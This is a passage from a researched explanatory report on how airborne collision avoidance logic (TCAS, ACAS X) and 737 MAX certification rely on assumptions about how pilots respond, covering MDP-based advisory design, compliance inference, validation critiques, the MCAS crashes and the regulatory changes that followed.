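| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The new software did much better when one pilot ignored the advisory, but slightly worse when both complied. In most of the 23 new near-collisions with compliant pilots, one aircraft was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute and had to change direction. While its climb or descent was slowing, both aircraft were moving the same way vertically, and the software reversed the advisory unnecessarily. Nearly all of these cases also involved a combination of new software and coarse altitude reporting that Chludzinski expected to be rare. The change to "Level off" resolved 60 encounters and worsened 17.

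These counts show that the value of the new logic depends on how often pilots fail to respond. They do not estimate the real risk of collision, because the simulation deliberately timed manoeuvres to cause trouble. If the simulations with one unresponsive pilot and those with two compliant pilots were equally numerous and realistic, version 7.1 would prevent more near-collisions than it caused if one pilot ignored the advisory in more than about 4 percent of encounters. In the European data, nearly 9 percent of pilots had not responded after 8 seconds.

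Version 7.1 can react to another crew's noncompliance, but it still times its advisories for a pilot who responds in 5 seconds. The designers of its successor replaced that fixed assumption with a probabilistic model of the pilot.

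## Calculating advice for a pilot who may not follow it

A pilot might respond to collision avoidance advice in one second, in ten or not at all. The software therefore has to weight the possible responses by how likely they are and choose the advice with the best average result, rather than plan around a single future path. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a way to do this, developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with funding from the FAA.

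### States, actions and costs

They treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the costs, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future.

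In their version, one aircraft has the collision avoidance system and the other does not. The state includes the difference in altitude between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, and their horizontal distance and relative horizontal motion. It also includes the current advisory and the advisory, if any, that the pilot is following. The pilot's response matters because, from the same starting position, an aircraft will soon be at a quite different altitude if its pilot has begun to climb than if the pilot has not.

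The system can stay silent, or it can tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Later it can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction, weaken it or end it.

A near-collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, carries a penalty of 1 unit. The penalty is 0.01 for issuing or reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of one millionth of a unit, which favors ending the alert once the danger is over.

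These numbers determine how many unnecessary alerts the designers will accept to prevent one near-collision. If we ignore later penalties, a new advisory is worth issuing only when it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. A designer who thinks pilots get too many alerts can raise the penalty for issuing an advisory, but a few more near-collisions will then happen.

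### Working backwards from the encounter

A computer finds the best action in every state with a method called dynamic programming, which starts at the end. When the aircraft pass each other, the cost is 1 if they are too close and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, the expected cost of an action is its own cost plus the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The computer gives each state the cost of its best action, then moves back another second and repeats the calculation. In symbols:

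Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here Jₖ(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of that action. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "min" is the lowest expected cost of any action a′ in each of them.

The calculation would be too large if it covered every combination of horizontal and vertical motion. Because the advisories change only vertical motion, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer split the problem in two. One table gives the probability that the aircraft will be too close horizontally in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 39 seconds. Another gives the expected cost of each action for every vertical situation at each of those times. In flight, the system only has to look up values in both tables and combine them. The smaller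 of the two vertical tables they built covers about 472,000 states, and a computer filled it in two and a half minutes.

### A pilot who responds by chance

TCAS assumes that pilots respond to an advisory after a fixed 5-second delay. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead assumed that, from the moment of the advisory, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to do so in each second. The average delay in their model is still 5 seconds, but about 17 percent of pilots respond at once, a third have not started after 5 seconds, and 13 percent have not started after 10.

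Suppose that, one second from now, the expected cost will be 0.006 if the pilot is climbing and 0.030 if the pilot has an advisory to climb but has not started. The expected cost of issuing the advisory is then 0.010, plus 1/6 of 0.006, plus 5/6 of 0.030, for a total of 0.036. If staying silent has an expected cost of 0.040, the system should issue the advisory. This comparison already accounts for slow pilots, so the designer does not need a separate rule for them.

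The designer also has to decide what to assume about a pilot's response when the advisory changes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models. In the simpler one, the pilot stops following the old advisory immediately and has a 1/4 chance each second of starting to follow the new one. In the more detailed one, the pilot has the same chance of switching but keeps following the old advisory until switching.

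This small difference changes the advice. If a pilot is descending and the system reverses the advisory to a climb, the fuller model predicts that the aircraft will probably keep descending for a few more seconds. The logic built on it therefore reverses advisories in more situations, to allow for the delay. It also strengthens a descent in some situations where the logic built on the simpler model leaves the advisory alone, because in the simpler model changing an advisory risks losing the pilot's current response.

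Both models assume that a pilot who has ignored an advisory for 8 seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard it. Real pilots do not seem to behave this way. In the European radar data, 22 climb advisories with no response at 8 seconds still had none at 12, whereas under this assumption about half of them would have had a response by then. Some pilots probably decide against an advisory and do not reconsider, rather than just responding slowly.

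### Inferring compliance from the aircraft's motion

Because the system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is following the advisory, it measures the aircraft's vertical speed every second and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the pilot is responding.

At each update, the system first uses the response model to predict how likely it is that the pilot has started responding. It then compares the new vertical speed with the speeds expected from a pilot who is responding and from one who is not. A single measurement is rarely conclusive, because the aircraft's vertical speed varies a little anyway.

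Suppose the system has just issued a climb advisory. Before any measurement, the probability that the pilot is responding is 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The aircraft then moves up slightly, which is three times as likely if the pilot is responding as if not. The odds become 3 to 5, a probability of about 38 percent. If the next two measurements are equally favourable, the probability rises to 73 percent and then 91 percent. If the aircraft instead flies on as before, and each measurement is three times as likely from a pilot who is not responding, the probability stays below 10 percent.

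The system chooses an action while it is still uncertain whether the pilot is responding. It calculates the expected cost of each action for a responding pilot and for an unresponsive one, then averages the two, weighted by the current probability of each. If the pilot seems not to be complying, the best action may change from continuing the advisory to strengthening or reversing it. TCAS can also reverse an advisory, but only under rules that its designers wrote for particular situations.

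Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe one simulated encounter. Nineteen seconds in, the expected cost was 0.044 for a descend advisory, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb advisory, so the system told the pilot to descend. It strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The pilot began to respond three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS, the first advisory came six seconds later and the encounter ended in a near-collision.

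In that encounter, the system put the probability of compliance at 95 percent ten seconds after the pilot had started to respond, when the advisory was about to end. In many encounters, the inference may therefore be too slow to determine whether the pilot is complying. It can still help the system choose between two actions it rates as nearly equal.

### Half a million simulated encounters

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested their logic on half a million encounters generated from a statistical model of US radar data. They also built a version for a regular pilot, who always takes exactly 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory. They tested every version, as well as TCAS, with regular pilots and with pilots simulated by each of the two probabilistic models.

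| Logic | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters, regular pilots | Variable pilots, simpler model | Variable pilots, fuller model | Encounters with an alert, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for regular pilots | 5.78 | 14.0 | 9.31 | 11.5% |
| Built for variable pilots, simpler model | 5.86 | 7.19 | 6.45 | 12.9% |
| Built for variable pilots, fuller model | 7.28 | 7.86 | 6.73 | 13.0% |
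| TCAS version 7.1 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The logic built for regular pilots had a near-collision rate 142 percent higher when pilots varied as the simpler model predicts. The logic built on the simpler model did about as well with regular pilots as the logic built for them. The difference between 5.86 and 5.78 is far smaller than the standard errors, which average about 10 percent of each estimate. Planning for variable pilots therefore did not measurably reduce safety when pilots were regular, and it roughly halved near-collisions when they varied.

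It did add about 14 alerts per 1,000 encounters, but that increase is small compared with the alert rate of TCAS, which alerted in nearly half of all encounters.

TCAS's performance declined about as much as that of the logic built for regular pilots. Its near-collision rate rose by 138 percent when pilots' response times varied. Its designers had added many special rules to cope with unexpected behaviour, which may help in the situations they were written for but gave little general protection against variable response times.

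The test favours the new logic in one respect, because the simulated pilots followed the same models that its designers used to build it. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) had already warned that errors in such a model could make a system vulnerable in real use. The table is somewhat reassuring, since the logic built on the simpler model also did well with pilots who followed the fuller one. But both kinds of pilot start to respond with the same probability of 1/6 per second, and neither refuses. The simulations also left out sensor noise and encounters in which both aircraft have a collision avoidance system.

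### Response depends on the advisory

A single probability for all pilots is still a simplification, because pilots follow some advisories much more often than others. Londner and Moss measured this variation in 80,955 encounters that radars near large US airports recorded between 2008 and 2016. They included only encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500.

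By this lenient standard, pilots responded to 56 percent of advisories, but to only 29 percent of those that opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent. These figures imply a response rate of about 71 percent for the remaining advisories.

The 29 percent figure combines two different situations. On approaches to parallel runways, pilots responded to 7 percent of the advisories that opposed their motion. Nearly all of these told a descending aircraft to climb, so following them would usually have meant giving up the landing. Away from parallel approaches, pilots responded to 47 percent of the advisories that opposed their motion.

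The definition of a response probably exaggerates how much less often pilots respond to advisories that oppose the aircraft's current motion. If an aircraft is already descending at 500 feet per minute and gets an advisory to descend, it meets the 400-foot threshold even if the pilot does nothing. When an advisory opposes the current motion, the pilot has to change the flight path to meet the threshold. Pilots may therefore respond deliberately to fewer than 71 percent of the other advisories.

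Londner and Moss then built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other, to predict the pilot's response in a given encounter. Five variables directly predicted that response: whether the advisory opposed the aircraft's current motion, whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the vertical speed. Away from parallel approaches, the predicted probability of compliance ranged from 19 percent under the least favourable combination of these variables to nearly 100 percent under the most favourable.

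### Why an average response rate can understate the risk

Suppose pilots get one advisory in each of 1,000 encounters. In 800 of these encounters, the aircraft would pass safely whatever the pilot did. The other 200 are dangerous, and one in ten ends in a near-collision if the pilot ignores the advisory. Pilots follow 70 percent of the advisories in the safe encounters but 20 percent in the dangerous ones, so they follow 60 percent overall.

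An analyst who applies the average everywhere will assume that pilots ignore 40 percent of the 200 dangerous advisories, or 80, which would lead to 8 near-collisions. Pilots actually ignore 160 of them, which leads to 16 near-collisions, so the analyst's estimate is half the true number even though the average is correct.

The error would go the other way if pilots complied most when the danger was greatest. Londner and Moss checked which case applies by simulating nearly four million encounters between aircraft at risk of collision. They ran the simulation once with a 66 percent chance of response to every initial climb or descend advisory, and once with a separately predicted chance for each encounter. The predictions also averaged 66 percent, but they produced a higher estimate of collision risk because pilots were less likely than average to respond in the encounters where a response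 would have helped most.

The geometry also makes this plausible. When an advisory opposes the current climb or descent, the aircraft is often heading towards the other one's altitude. The pilot has to make a large change, and doing nothing leaves the aircraft on the dangerous path. However, the simulation used response rates from real encounters that were mostly safe. Pilots might respond more often when a collision is imminent, but radar recordings contain too few such cases to tell.

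The same reasoning can change which advisory is best. Suppose descending would prevent a near-collision 95 percent of the time and climbing would prevent it 85 percent of the time. If pilots always comply, the system should tell them to descend. But if they follow a descend advisory only half the time and a climb advisory 80 percent of the time, the descend advisory prevents 47.5 percent of near-collisions and the climb advisory prevents 68 percent, so the system should tell them to climb.

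### From research to ACAS X

The FAA adopted the Markov decision approach for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main change as replacing a large collection of rules with a table of numbers that gives the expected cost of each advisory in each state. Updating ACAS X means loading a new table, whereas changing the rules of TCAS can have effects elsewhere that are hard to predict.

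They use a simplified example to show how the table depends on the assumed pilot. If every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, the system should issue no advisory when less than 5 seconds remain, since it could not take effect in time. If some pilots might respond at once, a late advisory might prevent the collision, so the system should issue it. The real table allows for a wide range of response delays.

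The table also sometimes makes the system wait before it alerts when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude. This surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. A short delay can show which aircraft will end up higher, and so avoid an advisory that the system would later have to reverse.

In early simulations, ACAS X issued 40 percent fewer alerts than TCAS. TCAS reduced the probability of a near-collision to 9.0 percent of what it would be with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 4.8 percent. But the early version of ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model they used to calculate the table.

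Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped to develop ACAS X, describe the finished design in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. ACAS X kept the random response delay, with a fixed chance that the pilot responds in each second. It also accounts for uncertainty about the aircraft's positions by averaging the costs over the positions that fit the sensor readings.

It is less clear whether ACAS X kept the inference about compliance. Katz and colleagues list the previous advisory as part of the state, but not whether the pilot is following it. The system can still react to a pilot who does nothing, because it recalculates the costs every second from the aircraft's actual altitude and vertical speed. This feedback is weaker than estimating the probability that the pilot has begun to comply.

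ACAS X changes little of what the pilot sees and hears. The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. Two ACAS Xa units also coordinate as two TCAS units do, because aircraft with the old and new systems will share airspace for years. Planning for poor compliance does not make pilots comply more often, although fewer unnecessary alerts might increase their trust in the remaining ones.

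By 2025, standards organisations in the US and Europe had published requirements for ACAS Xa, and the FAA had issued the order that manufacturers must follow to build an approved unit. The developers had flown 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months on flights across the United States. The rules still required TCAS on large aircraft. Other versions of ACAS X are for drones and helicopters. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington even though TCAS worked as intended. Katz and colleagues argue that the collision shows the need for the helicopter version.

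### Testing ACAS Xa with more realistic pilots

The designers of ACAS Xa planned for pilots whose responses vary, but its official tests mostly used pilots who respond consistently. Sybert Stroeve of the Dutch research centre NLR criticises this in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023). Validation studies usually simulate each encounter once with two pilots who respond exactly as the international standard assumes, and again with one pilot who never responds. They estimate the risk by weighting the two results according to how often pilots respond. This method leaves out pilots who respond late or weakly, and encounters in which neither pilot responds.

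Stroeve simulated TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa with several kinds of pilot. He used artificial encounters that would all have ended in near-collisions without a collision avoidance system, and repeated each one 20 times with different random errors. The table gives the number of near-collisions remaining per 10,000 encounters.

| Pilots in both aircraft | Straight paths, TCAS | Straight paths, ACAS Xa | Turns and changes in climb or descent, TCAS | Turns and changes in climb or descent, ACAS Xa |
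|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond, standard timing | 0.01 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Always respond, variable timing and strength | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| 10% ignore the first advisory but may follow a later one | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| 10% ignore the first advisory and all later ones | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |

The usual method would badly underestimate the risk from pilots who ignore advisories. When both aircraft flew straight with TCAS and one pilot never responded, 48 of 10,000 encounters ended in a near-collision. If pilots ignore 10 percent of advisories, the usual method takes 10 percent of that figure, or about 5 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, whereas Stroeve's simulation gave 111. Most of the gap comes from encounters in which both pilots ignored their advisories. If the pilots decide independently, that happens in 1 percent of encounters, or 100 in 10,000, and no software can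 prevent a collision when neither aircraft manoeuvres.

Stroeve concludes that the pilots' response matters far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. This result depends partly on his assumption that 10 percent of pilots ignore the first advisory, which is close to what European radar data and a large pilot survey suggest. The table also shows that, on straight paths, near-collisions fell by roughly 90 percent when pilots who had ignored one advisory were willing to follow the next, rather than ignoring that too. Real pilots seem to fall between these extremes, since in the European data they follow later advisories more often than first ones.

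ACAS Xa was better than TCAS in the most complicated encounters when pilots responded with standard timing, but slightly worse when their timing varied. This is surprising because ACAS Xa was designed for variable delays. The result does not mean that ACAS Xa is less safe overall, because Stroeve did not weight his encounters by how often they occur, and straight paths are far more common than combinations of turns and vertical changes. A European validation study he cites found that ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 percent safer than TCAS when pilots complied, and 47 percent safer when one pilot did not.

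Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, gives an example in which a slow response was worse than none. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa were descending and turning. The system advised the first crew to keep descending and the second to level off. With standard responses, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When the second crew did nothing, the system reversed the first crew's advisory to a climb, and the aircraft still passed 450 feet apart. When the second crew responded slowly, the system reversed both advisories just as that crew was beginning to level off, and the aircraft nearly collided.

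A test that included only pilots who respond promptly and pilots who never respond would miss this failure. Engineers now also use automated searches to find such rare combinations.

Stroeve's broader concern is that designers may tune a system to the weaknesses of their own tests. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to the logic. During official validation, analysts usually add altimeter errors to the results afterwards, as if a small error could only shift the final separation slightly. In Stroeve's simulations, a small error sometimes changed the advisory and led to a completely different outcome. For encounters with turns, vertical changes or both, including the errors from the start raised the estimated risk by 6 to 8 percent for TCAS, but by 10 to 63 percent for ACAS Xa. He suggests that ACAS Xa may have become too closely fitted to the simpler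 method of adding the errors afterwards.

The 63 percent increase is from a very small number. In encounters with turns only, the estimate for ACAS Xa rose from about 40 to 66 near-collisions per million, while TCAS had about 2,000. Stroeve did not test his explanation, which would require designers to tune the system again with the errors included. His argument about testing does not depend on that explanation. An approval test cannot reveal that the model of the pilot is wrong if it uses the same model as the system's designers did.

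He therefore wants regulators to test such systems with different pilot models from those the designers used, much as machine learning developers test a model on data held out of its training. Katz and colleagues report that outside groups often evaluate new collision avoidance systems before the standard is final. These groups can test how a system behaves with a stubborn or slow pilot, but the published standard for ACAS Xa omits the decision model and the costs behind its table, so it does not show them what the designers assumed about such a pilot.

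## Assumptions about pilots in aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of ACAS X had to specify how likely a pilot is to respond. For most other aircraft systems, a manufacturer seeking approval can assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, and decide on that basis how reliable the equipment must be. Boeing did this for a flight control function on the 737 MAX. Failures of that function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

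### How an assumed response changes a safety rating

Before a regulator approves an airliner, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and rates each failure by its effect on the flight. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, sets out three levels of severity that manufacturers had already used for years.

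| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Can a single failure be allowed to cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, or less control | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | A small number of people may die | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | No |

The effect of a fault often depends on what the pilots do. If a fault pushes the nose down and nobody responds, the aircraft crashes, but a pilot who corrects it at once has only some extra work. An analyst who assumes a prompt correction can therefore rate the fault as major instead of catastrophic. The lower rating makes the acceptable failure rate 10,000 times higher and allows the system to depend on a single sensor.

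Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in a million flight hours. That is a tenth of the rate allowed for a major failure. But if crews fail to recover in one case out of ten, the sensor causes a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, crews would have to recover in 999 cases out of 1,000. In some situations, pilots are much less reliable than that. In the European radar data on collision advisories, nearly 9 percent of pilots had not responded after 8 seconds.

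### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and later extended it to lower speeds.

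MCAS brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column. MCAS moved it when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had an angle of attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS.

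Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS waited 5 seconds and pushed the nose down again. This could repeat for as long as the false reading persisted and the pilots kept correcting the movement. They could end the cycle by setting two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim, and then trimming the aircraft manually.

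Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser as far as it could, and rated this failure as major in normal flight. The rating relied on assumptions that Boeing used for all its aircraft and that were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, and immediately trim away the remaining force. If the movement continued, it assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known failure, and carry out the existing procedure, which included the cutout switches. Boeing also assumed that memorised procedures "shall be followed".

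Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing wanted to know how pilots responded to this movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the failures that could produce it, such as a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore had only one problem to deal with, and everything they saw and felt was a sign of it.

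### What the crews faced

Three crews are known to have experienced the failure in flight, and each had several other warnings at the same time. The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which triggered further alerts. A stall warning normally calls for the pilot to lower the nose, but here MCAS was already pushing it dangerously low.

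Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, and that someone should have checked it after installation. The first officer asked the controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

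When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They countered with the trim switches, but MCAS activated again 5 seconds later. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, until they retracted them again. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

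Boeing had assumed that pilots would identify continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. The movement MCAS caused did not look much like that failure, because it stopped whenever the pilots used the trim switches and then started again. The Indonesian investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

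A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several trim movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the trim switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return almost immediately, and set them to cutout again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described the effects of a false reading and instructed pilots to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

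On 10 March 2019, just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. He fully countered the next movement, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently set them to cutout.

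They had now taken the most important step in the procedure, but they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. The crew may have restored the electric trim to relieve the force on the column. This also restored MCAS, which acted again 5 seconds later, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

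### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing's assumption had a reasonable basis. The runaway stabiliser procedure stopped MCAS whatever had activated it, as the earlier Lion Air flight showed, and the Ethiopian crew also had the new instructions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators gave MCAS's repeated inputs as the probable cause and called its activation unrecoverable. The NTSB disputed that it was unrecoverable. In comments on the investigation, quoted by Aviation Week, it argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the crew recover.

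However, a recoverable failure is safe to rate as major only if crews will actually recover often enough. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but if crews recovered 999 times in 1,000, the chance of two crashes in three independent encounters would be about three in a million. Even if crews had handled seven more cases that nobody reported, the chance would be less than one in 20,000.

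Earlier studies had given reasons for doubt. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a review for the FAA (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), describes a 1997 simulator experiment by Beringer and Harris in which 25 pilots of small aircraft faced a runaway trim. The pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to start acting, and all but one took more than 3 seconds. They took about another 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that fully solved the problem. Airline pilots might do better because they have more training and a second pilot to help.

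In a 2005 study, Au tested 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737. They sat in front of a poster of the cockpit while the experimenter described signs of failures, including a runaway stabiliser. The pilots thought they were helping to design new alerts, so they had not reviewed their procedures beforehand. They had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right checklist, and they left out, added or reordered steps. The poster lacked many of the cues in a real cockpit, which might have made the failures harder to identify. But the pilots were also under little stress, with no alarms sounding and no aircraft to fly.

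Memory may be part of the problem. Chandra and colleagues cite a finding that airline pilots study memory items, the steps they must know by heart, only before a proficiency check, which usually takes place every 6 or 12 months. One airline's runaway stabiliser checklist for the previous 737 had ten memory items. FAA guidance from 2017 recommends avoiding these where possible and having no more than three.

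Official guidance assumes that pilots respond much faster than these results suggest. For tests of autopilot failures, the FAA accepts an added delay of 3 seconds before the pilot corrects the problem in climb, cruise or descent. It accepts 1 second on approach and just after takeoff, when pilots should be watching closely. These figures do not apply directly to MCAS, which worked only with the autopilot off. The guidance for manual flight was vaguer and said that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls.

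### How to test an assumed response

A realistic test of MCAS would have started with the false sensor reading and included every alert it caused. It would also have taken the pilots by surprise, because surprise can change even a response they have just practised. Testers would have had to measure the pilots' whole response, not only their reaction time. In a 1986 study that Chandra and colleagues cite, pilots reacted to ground proximity warnings within about 5 seconds but often pulled up too gently to avoid the terrain.

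The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then the manufacturers of all other large US-certified aircraft, to consider how every alert that might accompany a failure could affect the pilots' response. Where pilots might not act as assumed, the manufacturer would have to improve the design, procedures or training to limit the consequences. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to make those methods part of certification. Finally, it wanted aircraft to have diagnostic tools that show the crew which action matters most when several alerts sound together.

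FAA guidance already let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, but one condition was that manufacturers design the system and its warnings to minimise crew errors. The NTSB thought Boeing could not properly judge whether it had done this without examining the combined alerts. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Sumwalt, by then the NTSB's chairman, said neither accident crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

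The FAA and the industry had known about this weakness for years. In 2002, a joint study found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design and called for better ways to validate assumed responses. In 2013, a joint working group warned that a failed sensor, including an angle of attack sensor, could produce a cascade of confusing indications and lead pilots to respond incorrectly.

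Better equipment may also make pilots' responses less dependable. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1998 industry study which found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but accidents in which crews responded badly to an engine malfunction were as frequent per flight as before. Crews therefore seem to have mishandled a larger share of malfunctions. The study suggests that this is partly because fewer pilots had started as flight engineers, a job that made them experts on engine problems.

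### The rules on crew error

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added section 25.1302 to US certification rules, which requires manufacturers to design flight deck equipment to minimise crew errors and to let crews detect and manage the errors they still make. For example, a computer might display a new route before following it, so that the pilots can catch a wrong entry. The section does not cover poor manual flying, or errors that result from malice or recklessness.

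Section 25.1302 mainly concerns mistakes crews make when using equipment. With MCAS, the equipment failed first, and Boeing had assumed the crew would recover. Section 25.1309 deals with this kind of case more directly. It contains the severity ratings and requires the aircraft to give the crew the information they need to correct an unsafe condition.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on human factors and the design of pilots' controls and displays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. It also forbids undue pressure on manufacturers' employees who do certification work for the FAA, and repeals two parts of a 2018 act that had directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by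 making full use of this delegation.

### What had changed by 2026

The clearest change was to the aircraft. When the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, the revised MCAS compared both angle-of-attack sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It also acted only once each time the angle became too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. A false reading from one sensor should therefore no longer create an emergency that depends on the crew responding quickly to MCAS.

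Changes to the general rules were more modest. The FAA's 2024 rule explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, but the FAA acknowledged that this was already industry practice. This requirement probably would not have prevented the original MCAS design, because it covers only catastrophic failures and Boeing had rated the MCAS failure as major. The rule also requires aircraft to inform the crew in time for them to act.

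The guidance that accompanies the 2024 rule addresses assumptions more directly. It responds to a 2014 NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. However, the rule lists four NTSB recommendations as addressed, and none of them comes from the 2019 report. The FAA said it was still carrying out section 115 of the 2020 law, partly by revising guidance such as this.

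Research does not yet provide a good basis for new assumptions about response times. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 voluntary reports and five accidents, including both 737 MAX crashes, but did not measure how long the crews took to respond. They concluded that experienced crews made better decisions and that time pressure could make responses worse. The 1997 experiment with small-aircraft pilots was one of the few studies they found that measured response times to malfunctions.

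Manufacturers have started to develop their own methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the recommendations made after the accidents. The review's main topics include assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the use of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). GAMA then published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method for finding likely crew errors during design, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Both are voluntary industry guidance.

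The 1- and 3-second delays also seem to remain in place. In December 2025, the FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* still listed the test guide that contains them and the original 2013 guidance on section 25.1302. This is weak evidence, because the same list included a document the FAA had replaced in 2024.

In August 2026, the FAA was seeking comments on *Draft AC 20-175A*, its new human factors guidance for cockpit controls. AIN (2026) reports that the draft also applies to new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically. It covers switches, touchscreens and speech commands but excludes flight controls, so it would do little to change how a manufacturer assesses a function like MCAS.

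## Searching a design for dangerous human errors before it is used

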